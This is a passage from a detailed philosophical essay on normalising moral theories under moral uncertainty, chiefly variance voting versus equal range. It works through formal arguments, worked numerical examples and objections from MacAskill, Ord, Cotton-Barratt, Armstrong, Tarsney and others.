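| Mean minus minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.071 | 12% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.026 | 28% |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.015 | 40% |

With equal variance, the agent divides Theory 1's gap by 0.5 to get 2 and Theory 2's gap by 0.071 to get 0.28. The break-even credence is 0.28 / (0.28 + 2), or about 12 per cent, which is six times the figure for equal range but still far from 50 per cent. The two extreme options account for more than 99 per cent of Theory 2's variance, because squaring gives large distances much more weight than small ones. Theory 2 therefore has a lot of influence on choices that involve those two options and much less on other choices.

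Anyone who only wanted to stop theories like Theory 1 from dominating ordinary choices would prefer either of the last two measures to the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their examples, which count against equal range, do not show which of the other three measures is best. They therefore offer two more formal arguments, each starting from a different definition of "say".

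### Distance from the uniform theory

The first argument starts from uniform theories, which give every option the same value and so never affect the choice. If an agent divides another theory's values by larger and larger numbers, those values become almost uniform and the theory's influence fades. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose measuring a theory's influence by how far its values are from those of the nearest uniform theory.

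We can treat a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The uniform theories, which give every option the same value, form a straight line. With two options, for example, a theory that gives them values of −4 and 1 is 3.54 units from the line, and one that gives them values of 3 and 4 is 0.71 units from it. The first theory has five times as much influence as the second because the gap between its values is five times as large.

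The proof is short. The squared distance from a theory with values p₁, ..., pₙ to the uniform theory with value a is

(p₁ − a)² + (p₂ − a)² + ... + (pₙ − a)²

This sum is smallest when a is the mean of the values. The distance to the line is then the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, which equals √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for every theory, theories at the same distance from the line have the same standard deviation, and so the same variance.

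The argument's three main premises are that a theory's say is its distance from the uniform theory, that the right measure of distance is Euclidean, and that every option counts equally. The first seems reasonable as a definition of potential influence, but the other two are more doubtful.

Other standard measures of distance give different results. One adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, like the distance walked along a grid of streets. The nearest uniform theory then has the median as its value, and equal distance means an equal mean absolute deviation from the median. Another counts only the largest difference in any coordinate. The nearest uniform theory then lies halfway between the best and worst values, and the distance is half the range, so this measure leads back to equal range. The result depends largely on which measure is chosen. In the hundred-option example,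 the break-even credence is 40 per cent with the grid measure, 12 per cent with the Euclidean measure and 2 per cent with the largest-difference measure.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend Euclidean distance on the ground that it treats all directions in the space equally. This is a real mathematical advantage, but its moral significance is hard to see. Each axis stands for an option, and a direction between two axes stands for a mixture of changes in the value of both. Equal say does not seem to require counting such mixtures exactly as Euclidean geometry does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" and that this argument alone does not establish variance normalisation. The 2020 book presents the argument less formally, calls variance voting the unique way to give equal say on this understanding, and does not discuss the other distances.

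The third premise makes the result depend on how the agent divides up her options. Suppose she could carry out option C in the first example with either hand, and she lists the two versions separately. T1's values are now 10, 9, 0 and 0, and T2's are 0, 90, 100 and 100. The standard deviations change from 4.50 to 4.76 for T1 and from 44.97 to 42.06 for T2, and the credence in T2 at which B overtakes A falls from 10 to 8.9 per cent. An agent with a credence of 9.5 per cent in T2 would switch from A to B for no moral reason. She could avoid this by giving the two versions half the weight each, but then she needs a way to decide each option's weight.

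### The expected gain from a small rise in credence

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power from the study of elections. A voter's power is the probability that her vote will decide the result, if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. Theories differ in credence, whereas each voter has one vote, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the effect of a tiny rise in the agent's credence in a theory. Every theory should benefit equally from a rise of the same size.

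They consider two ways to measure the benefit. The simpler one is the probability that the rise changes the decision. The other also counts how much better, according to the theory, the new choice is than the old one. They prefer the second because some decisions matter much more than others under a given theory. According to utilitarianism, for example, deciding whether to prick someone with a pin matters far less than deciding whether to let a million people die.

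The proof starts with the agent's combined evaluation of the options before the rise, which we can call S. If she adds a small credence p in theory T and scales down everything else to make room, her new evaluation is (1 − p)S + pT. Suppose that S ranks option B above option A, but that A is better according to T by a gap of d. The new evaluation ranks A above B only if B's lead in S was smaller than

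p × d / (1 − p)

When p is small, the probability that B's lead was that small is proportional to p × d, so doubling the gap d doubles the chance of reversing the ranking. The chance that the rise affects three or more options at once is proportional to p², so it becomes negligible as p shrinks.

If the benefit is only the probability of changing the decision, each pair of options contributes in proportion to d. Adding up over all pairs gives the mean absolute difference, so this version supports using that difference as the yardstick. If the benefit also includes the improvement according to the theory, each pair contributes the probability multiplied by the gain, which is proportional to d². A gap ten times as large is ten times as likely to change the decision and brings ten times the gain, so it contributes 100 times as much. The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options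 is twice the variance, so all theories get the same expected benefit only if they have the same variance.

The gain from a changed decision has to be measured in some unit, but the original problem was that the theories lack a common unit. The authors require the agent to measure the gain on the same scale she uses to make the decision. With this requirement, variance normalisation is the only method that gives all theories equal say in the second sense.

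This argument does not need a measure of distance, and MacAskill and colleagues find it the more compelling of the two. Weighting by gain also seems natural, because maximising expected choiceworthiness treats gains the same way. But the proof depends on strong assumptions about what the agent does not yet know. The most important is that S is symmetric between options, so swapping their labels would not change any probabilities. This follows the usual practice in measuring voting power, which is to ignore what is known about the voters' opinions.

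Moral theories agree about a great deal, which makes them unlike unknown voters. Almost all of them rank torturing a stranger below doing nothing, so a small rise in credence in one theory has almost no chance of reversing that ranking. But under equal variance, a theory's large gap between torture and doing nothing still adds to its variance, so the agent scales down all its other gaps. A theory will therefore have less actual influence if its largest gaps fall where other theories agree with it than if they fall where others disagree. An advocate could reply that equal say concerns influence before anyone knows the other theories' verdicts. This reply is coherent, but it may be less attractive to someone who wants theories to have equal influence on the decisions she will actually face.

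The proof also assumes that whether an option appears in a choice is independent of which other options appear. This is unrealistic, since lying to the murderer and telling the murderer the truth almost always appear in the same choice. Without the assumption, the same reasoning would lead us to weight the squared gap between two options by how often they appear together. The result would resemble the variance but could rescale some theories quite differently.

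Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best method of its kind. It follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument, and it is the only method that both arguments can support. That seems a fair reason to treat it as the leading candidate, but it doesn't prove that equal say requires equal variance, because a slightly different assumption in each argument leads to a different method.

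### Support for other yardsticks

Equal range also has formal support in economics, where the problem is to combine different people's preferences. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) start from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice. They prove that the only rule satisfying all of these conditions is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up.

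Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive the same rule in a different way. Their main new condition says that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. The condition is appealing, but Karni and Weymark assume that strength of preference is measured on the 0-to-1 scale. They describe this as a normative judgement and do not claim that it is the only possible measure. If they had measured strength in standard deviations, the same reasoning would have led to equal variance, so their theorem gives little independent reason to prefer equal range.

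Leicht (2023) proposes another way to normalise theories, in which each has the same total amount of choiceworthiness to distribute across the options, like voters who each have a fixed number of points to divide among candidates. Leicht also defends this method by appeal to the principle of equal say, which is evidently loose enough to support several incompatible methods.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, came away less confident than they did. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes of their joint search for a principled method that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they found no normalisation that was clearly better than the others in every way. To his surprise, equal range, which he calls the "dumbest" of the methods, had the best formal properties.

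Equal range does not change when someone adds an exact copy of an existing option, because a copy cannot be better than the best option or worse than the worst. Equal variance does change, as the example of the two hands showed. Equal variance can also give different results when the agent distinguishes situations that are identical in every respect that matters to any of the theories, a failure that Armstrong considers a big worry.

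Under equal variance, a detail that is irrelevant on every theory can change the theories' relative weights. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face situation R or situation S, and chooses between two acts in each. On one theory, only her choice in R matters, and the better act is worth 1 and the worse act 0. A second theory assigns the same values, but only to her choice in S. Her options are complete plans that specify an act for each situation, and both theories have a standard deviation of 0.25 over those plans. Now suppose that in R she will also notice whether a distant star looks a little too red or a little too blue, which are equally likely. The colour is irrelevant on both theories, but her plans can now specify a different act for each colour. Half of the plans now specify the better act for one colour and the worse act for the other, so the first theory's standard deviation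 falls to about 0.18. Equal variance therefore raises that theory's weight relative to the other by about 41 per cent. Equal range leaves the weights unchanged, because the first theory's range is 0.5 with or without the star.

Equal range still gives the wrong answer in Sophie's case, so these results do not make it the better method overall. Armstrong also doubts that the worst possible outcome should affect the scale, and suspects that letting it do so would leave the agent open to extortion. In favour of variance normalisation, Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that it resists strategic exaggeration in some circumstances, provided the exaggerator does not know the other participants' values. This would be useful if each theory's supporters supplied its values.

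Armstrong prefers to equalise the distance between the mean and the maximum, a measure that Sepielli mentioned only as a counterexample. The mean is what the agent can expect from acting at random, and the maximum is what she can achieve by following the theory perfectly, so the distance measures how much she can gain, by the theory's standard, through her choices. This gives some reason to treat the disaster and triumph theories differently, but their influence remains unequal.

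In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong finds problems with this method too. It is unclear what acting at random means, and a random plan may include acts that no theory would recommend. Armstrong suggests using a lottery instead, in which the agent picks a theory at random, with probabilities equal to her credences, and does what it recommends. She then divides each theory's values by the difference between its best option and the expected result of the lottery. Copies of options no longer matter, but more probable theories gain weight from the rescaling as well as from their credences. Suppose she has credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two theories, and each theory's favourite option is worth 1 by its own standard and 0 by the other's. The lottery is worth 0.9 according to the first theory and 0.1 according to the second, so the differences are 0.1 and 0.9.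 Once she has rescaled the theories and multiplied by her credences, the first has 81 times the weight of the second, although it is only nine times as probable. Armstrong mentions possible corrections, but finds that in some cases they make the result jump suddenly.

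## Choosing the options to normalise over

Armstrong objects that adding an exact copy of an option can change the result under equal variance. The problem is wider than copies, because a theory's standard deviation depends on which options the agent counts and how much weight she gives each one. She has to decide both before rescaling any theory.

### Duplicate options

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with four options and two theories that start with the same variance.

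| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |
| Variance with D listed once | 54 | 54 |
| Variance with D listed twice | 59.2 | 66.2 |

In the last row, the agent notices two morally equivalent ways of carrying out D and lists them separately. She then has to shrink T2's values by about 5 per cent relative to T1's to make the variances equal again.

A is better than B and C on both theories, so she will choose either A or D. A is 18 points better than D according to T1, and D is 12 points better than A according to T2. With D listed once, she chooses D if her credence in T2 is above 60 per cent. With D listed twice, the threshold is 61.3 per cent, and with a thousand versions of D it is about 63 per cent. The shift is small, but it's odd that having more ways to do D makes her less inclined to do it.

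MacAskill and his co-authors solve this with a measure, which gives every set of options a size from 0 to 1. The set of all options has size 1, and the size of two sets that do not overlap is the sum of their sizes. They compare it to the area of regions within a shape. If m(A) is the size of option A, the agent calculates each theory's mean and variance as

μ = Σ m(A) × CW(A)

σ² = Σ m(A) × (CW(A) − μ)²

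If each of the four options has size 1/4, both variances are 54, as before. When she divides D into two versions, she also divides its size between them, and both variances stay at 54 whether the versions get 1/8 each or unequal shares.

A measure also lets us handle infinitely many options, because infinitely many sizes can add up to a finite total. For example, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

### Where the sizes come from

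The measure removes the problem of duplicates, but the sizes it assigns to the options affect the decision. If D has size 0.1 and the other three options have size 0.3 each, the agent should choose D when her credence in T2 is above 56 per cent. If D has size 0.7 and the others have size 0.1 each, the threshold is 62 per cent. An agent with 60 per cent credence in T2 would therefore choose D with the first measure and A with the second.

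The 2020 book does not say how to choose the sizes, only that they need not be the agent's credences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make a definite proposal in an article published the same year, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They first consider using the agent's current credences about her options. These change as she learns and makes decisions, so the relative weights of the theories would change too. She could then face a choice in which she ought to take one option even though she knows she would afterwards wish she had taken another.

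They therefore prefer her fundamental prior, the credence she would give each option before she had any evidence. This prior never changes. If probabilities are purely subjective, it is just a fact about her psychology. If there are objective rules for assigning probabilities, those rules limit what it can be.

This proposal makes the sizes stable, but it seems very hard to apply, since people cannot usually report what they would have believed before any evidence. Two agents with the same options and the same credences in the same theories can also reach different verdicts because their priors differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the right normalisation varies from person to person. A critic could still object that an option's prior probability has no obvious moral importance, and so should not affect how much a theory counts.

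### Narrow and broad normalisation

Narrow normalisation uses only the options available in the present choice, while broad normalisation uses all conceivable options. Broad normalisation needs careful definition because, on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on the alternatives. Saving one drowning child might be admirable if the only alternative is to save nobody, but wrong if the agent could just as easily save two. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors avoid this problem by calculating a theory's variance within each set of options the agent might face. They average these variances, weighting each by the agent's prior probability of facing that set.

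The book tentatively favours narrow normalisation, while the article favours broad normalisation, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both.

The main argument for the narrow method is practical. An agent usually has at least a rough idea of the options in front of her, but to use the broad method she would need to know roughly where each one falls among all possible options, and it is hard to see how she could find that out. MacAskill and colleagues add that the narrow method better handles theories on which some options are incomparable, since even a small credence in such a theory could make the options incomparable overall.

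The article responds to the practical argument that the authors want a criterion for what it is correct to do, and that which rules people should try to follow is a separate question. That distinction is fair, but anyone building a decision rule needs at least an approximation to the criterion, and an approximation to a quantity that nobody can estimate is difficult to check.

### Objections to comparing theories one choice at a time

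Sepielli raised several objections to Lockhart's principle of equal range that arise because Lockhart applied it within each choice. These objections also count against narrow variance voting.

One problem with a narrow method is that it cannot reflect that some choices matter much more than others according to a given theory. If there are two options with equal weight, one is always one standard deviation above the mean and the other is one below it, so the gap is two standard deviations for every theory that is not indifferent. The gap is the same whether a theory treats the choice as one between a pinprick and no pinprick or as one between a million deaths and none. The agent therefore does whatever the theories with more than half of her credence favour. Under a narrow method, Baker's agent, who has a credence of 2/3 in utilitarianism, should lie to avoid the awkward moment, however wrong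 lying is according to Kantian deontology.

Sepielli also objects that the comparisons are inconsistent from one choice to the next. In the earlier example, A, B and C had values of 10, 9 and 0 under T1, and 0, 90 and 100 under T2. After normalisation, the gap between A and B was nine times as large under T2 as under T1. If C is not available, the two gaps are equal after normalisation, although the original values of A and B are the same as before under both theories.

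The book replies that both objections assume facts that do not exist. It recommends variance voting for theories that have no common scale. If there is no truth about how differences in value compare between such theories, no choice has higher stakes on one theory than on another. Variance voting is then only a way to reach a decision, and it cannot get the comparison wrong. This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency, at least for theories that really are incomparable.

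The reply does not work against a third objection. Tarsney writes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that, because the comparisons are inconsistent, the agent may have to choose a course of action knowing that some alternative is better according to every theory she takes seriously. We can construct a case in which narrow variance voting has this result. The agent has a credence of one third in each of three theories, R, S and T, and will receive three offers. Refusing an offer is worth 0, and the values of separate offers add up.

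| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Accept the second offer | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept the third offer | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Accept all three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

For each offer, two of the three theories favour accepting, so the agent accepts them all and ends up 8 points worse off on every theory than if she had refused them all. We can see that this is a mistake without comparing the theories' units.

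She could avoid it by treating the three offers as a single choice among eight plans. The theories then have equal variance without rescaling, and the best plan is to refuse everything. But she can only do this if she knows which offers are coming. The more future choices she includes in the plan, the closer she comes to broad normalisation and its practical difficulties.

Broad normalisation avoids this problem because it fixes one unit for each theory and uses it in every choice. The totals for the separate offers then add up to the total for the whole course of action, so the agent never accepts a package that is worse on every theory.

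### Uncertainty about the facts

When the agent is unsure what her options will lead to, she also has to decide whether to normalise their expected values or the values of their possible outcomes. Tarsney raised this problem with MacAskill and his co-authors in private communication, with this case. The agent has a credence of 4/9 in T1, which values options A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. She has a credence of 5/9 in T2, on which the values depend on the state of the world. That 5/9 divides into 2/9 for T2 together with a state in which the values are again 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 for T2 together with a state in which they are 0, 10 and 20.

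According to T2, the expected values are 8, 10 and 12, which are close together because the two states nearly cancel out. Normalising to equal variance spreads them as widely as T1's. The agent has more credence in T2, so she chooses C. She then rules out the first state, which leaves her with credences of 4/7 in T1 and 3/7 in T2, and she now chooses A. She switches to A because she has ruled out a state in which A was the best option according to T2.

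MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how to solve this, but they currently favour averaging over facts and theories together, using the value each theory assigns to each outcome. The agent then chooses A both before and after she learns the facts. However, this approach takes a plain average in every case, so it overrides theories that require caution about risk.

### Removing an option that nobody chose

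Narrow methods also violate Contraction Consistency, the requirement that removing options that are not among the best should not change which options are best. This requirement is closely related to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option the agent does not choose should not change which of the others the agent chooses.

The book's example is Jason, a manager who has to hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason has credence in three moral views. The book gives only each view's ranking of the applicants, but we can apply variance voting by assuming that each view's values are evenly spaced.

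| | Virtue theory (30%) | Non-consequentialism (30%) | Consequentialism (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

All three views already have the same variance, so Jason should hire C. If A withdraws, only two options are left, and the one with more credence behind it wins. Virtue theory and non-consequentialism, which together have 60 per cent of the credence, both favour B over C, so Jason should now hire B, even though he would not have hired A anyway.

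Two theories are enough to produce the same effect. In the example where T1 valued the options at 10, 9 and 0, an agent with 30 per cent credence in T2 chooses B. If C becomes unavailable, she switches to A, which is only slightly better than B according to T1 and far worse according to T2.

MacAskill and his co-authors are unsure how serious a problem it is that narrow normalisation violates Contraction Consistency. They are not persuaded by the two main reasons for insisting on Contraction Consistency, but they say it would be reasonable to prefer broad normalisation because of the violation.

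One reason is that the agent may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave her worse off. If Jason considers the applicants in pairs, he prefers B to C with 60 per cent of his credence, A to B with 70 per cent and C to A with 70 per cent, so his preferences run in a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a case with the same structure to prove that every narrow method based on a statistical property of the theories can produce circular recommendations. They count this as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one.

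Suppose Jason has provisionally chosen C, and someone offers to let him switch applicants for a small fee each time, which is a loss according to every theory. He pays to switch from C to B, then from B to A, and then from A back to C. He now has the applicant he started with and has paid three fees.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such arguments work, and cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argued in 2017 that agents whose preferences are circular across different choices are not vulnerable to money pumps. Jason could avoid this simple pump by looking ahead, if the trades end as soon as he refuses one. He knows that he would accept the last trade, so if he switches from B to A, he will end up with C and have paid three fees. He prefers B, so he refuses the second trade. He pays one fee and hires B, which most of his credence favours over C. Philosophers have designed other pumps for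 agents who look ahead, so this does not settle the dispute.

The other reason comes from elections, where violations of Contraction Consistency encourage tactical voting. If virtue theory were misreported as ranking B first, A second and C third, the totals would be 0.7 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.1 for C. B would win, giving virtue theory its true second choice instead of its last. The book replies that a theory is not an agent and cannot misreport its ranking, and that a decision-maker who misstates it deceives only herself. This is right for one person thinking through her own uncertainty, but it would not be right for an institution that asks each theory's supporters to supply its values.

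### Outliers and large menus

A heavy-tailed theory is a hard test for variance normalisation. In the simplest case, the theory values one option at V and the other n − 1 options at 0. If all options have equal weight, we can calculate that the mean is V/n and the standard deviation is V√(n − 1)/n. Dividing the gap, V, by the standard deviation gives a normalised gap of

n / √(n − 1)

V has dropped out, so the result is the same whether the theory puts the stakes at a hundred lives or a hundred trillion, but the number of options still matters. The table below compares this theory with a rival that divides the options as evenly as possible into a good half and a bad half, which gives the rival a normalised gap of about 2. It shows the credence the first theory needs to prevail when the two conflict over the outlying option.

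| Number of options | Normalised gap for the outlier | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 37.5% |
| 101 | 10.1 | 16.5% |
| 10,001 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Without normalisation, the break-even credence approaches zero as V grows, so equal variance is an improvement. But low-credence theories regain some influence when the menu is large. With 10,001 options, a theory with 3 per cent credence can outweigh one with 97 per cent.

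If the agent uses a measure, the outlier's share of it, m, replaces 1/n, and the normalised gap is 1/√(m(1 − m)). The gap is therefore largest for options with a tiny share. This matters most for broad normalisation, which may include many rare and extreme options.

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this can happen. For any theory with a finite variance, options at least k standard deviations from the mean make up at most 1/k² of the measure. Suppose one theory has 1 per cent credence, and its rival has 99 per cent credence and a gap of 2 standard deviations between the two options. The first theory prevails only if its own gap is more than 198 standard deviations, which puts at least one of the options more than 99 standard deviations from that theory's mean. Such options make up less than 1/9,801 of the measure. Under broad normalisation with a single measure over options, a theory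 with so little credence can therefore overrule an ordinary gap only in choices that involve very unusual options. A much smaller gap is enough when the rival's gap is small, as it was when Sophie had to decide whether to lie to save her family.

The same outlier leaves the theory with almost no influence over the choice among the remaining options. Suppose there are 101 options, and the theory values one, a catastrophe, at −1,000,000, half of the others at 0 and half at 1. The standard deviation is about 99,000, so normalisation shrinks the gap between an option valued at 0 and one valued at 1 to about 0.00001. A rival theory that ranks those two options the other way, with a normalised gap of 2, then outweighs the first at any credence above about 0.0005 per cent. An agent with 99.9 per cent credence in the first theory and 0.1 per cent in the rival will still avoid the catastrophe, but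 she will follow the rival whenever the two theories conflict over the other hundred options.

Under narrow normalisation, whether the agent follows the theory she believes depends on whether the catastrophe is an available option. If it is not, the gap between the ordinary options returns to 2 and she follows that theory. Removing an option she would never have chosen therefore changes her choice, which is a particularly damaging violation of Contraction Consistency. Ecoffet and Lehman built a trolley problem with a doomsday option to study how a learning agent would respond.

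### Infinite variance

Some theories, such as the Total View, set no limit on how good or bad an option can be. Equal range cannot normalise such a theory when there is no best or worst option. Sepielli suggested, without endorsing it, a broad version of Lockhart's principle that treats the best conceivable options as equally good across theories and the worst as equally bad. Tarsney notes that this version allows no comparison with theories that have no maximum or minimum value, including most forms of consequentialism.

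MacAskill and colleagues say that one advantage of variance voting is that it can handle many unbounded theories. Such a theory can still have a finite variance, as long as the measure of the extreme options falls quickly enough relative to the growth in their values.

Whether the variance is finite depends on the measure. Suppose there is one option for each whole number N, and that it saves N lives. If the measure gives each option a size proportional to 1/N⁴, the sum for the variance includes N² × 1/N⁴, or 1/N², for every N, and is finite. If the sizes are proportional to 1/N³, the mean is still finite, but the sum for the variance includes 1/N for every N and grows without limit. Normalising the theory then requires dividing by infinity. Either the procedure is undefined, or every difference in value between options becomes zero and the theory has no effect on the agent's choice, even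 if she is almost certain that it is true.

She could leave out options above some size, but then the limit she picks may determine how much the theory counts. If the probability of an option involving N lives is proportional to 1/N², the standard deviation is about 78,000 lives with a limit of ten billion lives and about 780,000 with a limit of a trillion. Raising the limit would therefore cut the theory's influence by nine tenths, even though the added options have almost no chance of arising.

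A footnote in the 2020 book restricts the geometric argument for equal variance, in which each option is a coordinate, to finitely many options. Baker reads this footnote as restricting variance voting itself, but the book later uses a measure to extend the method to unbounded theories. The voting-power proof in the article allows infinitely many options in total but only finitely many in any one choice. An agent can therefore use variance voting to choose among infinitely many options whenever the variances are finite, but neither argument shows that this would give the theories equal say.

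## Judging whether normalisation is justified

Variance normalisation gives every theory the same spread of choiceworthiness, which removes any difference in overall stakes between them. This discards information that should affect an agent's choice if more really is at stake according to one theory than according to another, but not if there is no fact about how the stakes compare. The agent therefore needs a view about which is true of the theories she is considering, and philosophers have taken three main positions.

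### Sceptics

Sceptics hold that theories never, or almost never, share a scale. MacAskill and colleagues attribute the stronger view to James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, and the weaker one to John Broome. The most general sceptical argument is that if a theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, its unit is arbitrary, so nothing in two such theories determines how their units compare.

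Comparison can fail even between closely related theories, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues show that this agreement cannot be used to fix a common unit, because assuming that saving one person has the same value on both theories leads to contradictory exchange rates. Suppose a drug would give a patient nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If the patient is 16, saving her is worth 9 according to utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 according to prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If she is 64, the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

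In other cases the comparison seems obvious. Two versions of utilitarianism might differ only over whether animals count, and saving a human life seems to be worth the same on both. People also compare moral views in ordinary conversation. If James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination, we understand that Jane considers it worse than James does.

A sceptic could answer that such remarks only compare ranks. Perhaps James puts extramarital sex around the 40th percentile of all options and Jane puts it around the 20th. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ranks cannot explain why it seems right to avoid factory-farmed chicken when one thinks animals probably have no rights. That judgement depends on how much worse eating the chicken would be if animals did have rights. I think this is a good answer to anyone who says that theories are never comparable.

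It is compatible with a milder scepticism about comparing theories that have little in common, such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Tarsney holds a view of this kind. He looks for classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison, but does not offer a method that covers every pair.

### Structuralists

Structuralists hold that theories do share a scale and that the shape of their value functions determines it. On this view, equal range or equal variance is a fact about how theories compare, so normalising them never discards real differences in stakes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, cites a similar claim about people. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that giving everyone's preferences the same range is the only way to compare their strength. Structuralism also answers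 the argument from the arbitrary unit, because it needs only a theory's value function.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that normalisation gives the wrong comparisons. One of their examples has three options and two versions of utilitarianism. On the second version, an animal's life is worth half a human's.

| | Only humans count | All sentient creatures count |
|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 |
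| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

The standard deviations are about 47 and 216. To make them equal, we must shrink the second column until 100 humans are worth about 22. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would therefore have to conclude that humans matter about a fifth as much as she had thought. It seems far more natural for her to keep her view of humans and conclude that there is more value in the world.

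Their other examples raise similar problems for structuralism. Meursault gradually loses his moral beliefs, first in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. Intuitively, less and less is at stake on his view. But a structuralist has to say that whatever he still values becomes more important to compensate, until he loses the last value and nothing is at stake.

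Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he is sure how they would trade off if both did. One option offers pleasure worth 100 and another offers achievement worth 200. When a structuralist compares the theory that values only pleasure with the theory that values only achievement, she treats these two goods as equal, which contradicts Abel's view that the achievement would be worth twice as much. Beth thinks that pleasure and achievement could not be compared if both had value, but a structuralist must still compare them in her case.

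Abel's and Meursault's beliefs about how the stakes differ may be false, but these examples only require the beliefs to be reasonable, and it is hard to deny that they are. If they are reasonable, two theories with the same variance after rescaling may still differ in what is at stake. The case for variance voting then has to rest on the claim that it is a fair way to decide when there is no better comparison.

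### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues defend a third view, on which choiceworthiness has a scale of its own that different theories can share. They compare it to mass. A world just like ours but with every object's mass doubled would have the same ratios between masses, so it would differ from ours only if mass is an intrinsic property of each object and not just a matter of relations between objects. MacAskill and colleagues hold that choiceworthiness is an intrinsic property of options, so we can compare how much of it an option would have if one theory were true with how much it would have if another were. This is why they count a theory and its amplified version as distinct.

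The account explains what a comparison means but not how to make one. An agent has to rely on the same intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics to spread her credence over the amplifications of each theory. These plausibly count against a version of prioritarianism that values a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country a million times as highly as utilitarianism does. It is less clear how they bear on the size of a Kantian duty relative to a quantity of pleasure.

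Ross suggested inferring how the stakes of different theories compare from what the agent ought to do. Suppose Kate has 80 per cent credence in common-sense views about spending and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to people in extreme poverty. If she ought to donate, the difference in value between donating and not donating must be at least four times as large on Singer's view as on the common-sense view. This approach would remove much fanaticism by definition, because a theory that clearly should not decide a choice could not have stakes large enough to do so. MacAskill and colleagues object that it reverses the order of explanation, since we judge that Kate should donate because we already think more is at stake if Singer is right. The same objection counts against choosing a scale merely because it avoids fanatical results.

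### The limited role of variance voting

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting only for incomparable theories, not as a general remedy for fanaticism. For theories that share a scale, they use plain MEC, which keeps all the differences in stakes. Their universal scale allows comparisons between many theories that had seemed incomparable, so the more widely it applies, the less often an agent should use variance voting.

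When an agent has credence in some theories that share a scale and others that do not, MacAskill and colleagues tell her to pool the values of the comparable theories and make the variance of the whole pool equal to the variance of each incomparable theory. She divides all the comparable theories' values by the same number, so their relative stakes stay the same.

We can show a defect in this procedure with two options, A and B. The agent has credence in theory M, in a version of M amplified a thousandfold, and in theory N, which is not comparable with either.

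| | Credence | Favours | Original gap | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | A | 2 | 0.003 |
| M, amplified | 0.1% | A | 2,000 | 2.83 |
| N | 39.9% | B | 2 | 2 |

The amplified version widens the spread of the pooled values so much that ordinary M has almost no influence. The weighted total is about 0.80 in favour of B and less than 0.01 in favour of A, so the agent chooses B. If she moved the 0.1 per cent of her credence back to ordinary M, she would choose A. A tiny credence in a high-stakes version of M therefore makes her reject the option that both versions favour. MacAskill and colleagues do not say whether to weight the pooled values by credence, but doing so raises the total for A only to about 0.08. Since they also think that agents should spread their credence over amplified theories, this could happen often.

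### Doug's lie

MacAskill and colleagues discuss fanaticism through the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which gives saving the ten a value of 10 and lying a value of −0.01. He has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory, on which saving lives is good but lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If absolutism makes the lie infinitely wrong, MEC forbids it however small his credence in absolutism, even though it seems obvious that he should lie.

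One of Ross's two replies was to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive. MacAskill and colleagues answer that there is no conclusion to accept, because MEC gives no verdict when someone has credence in rival absolutist theories.

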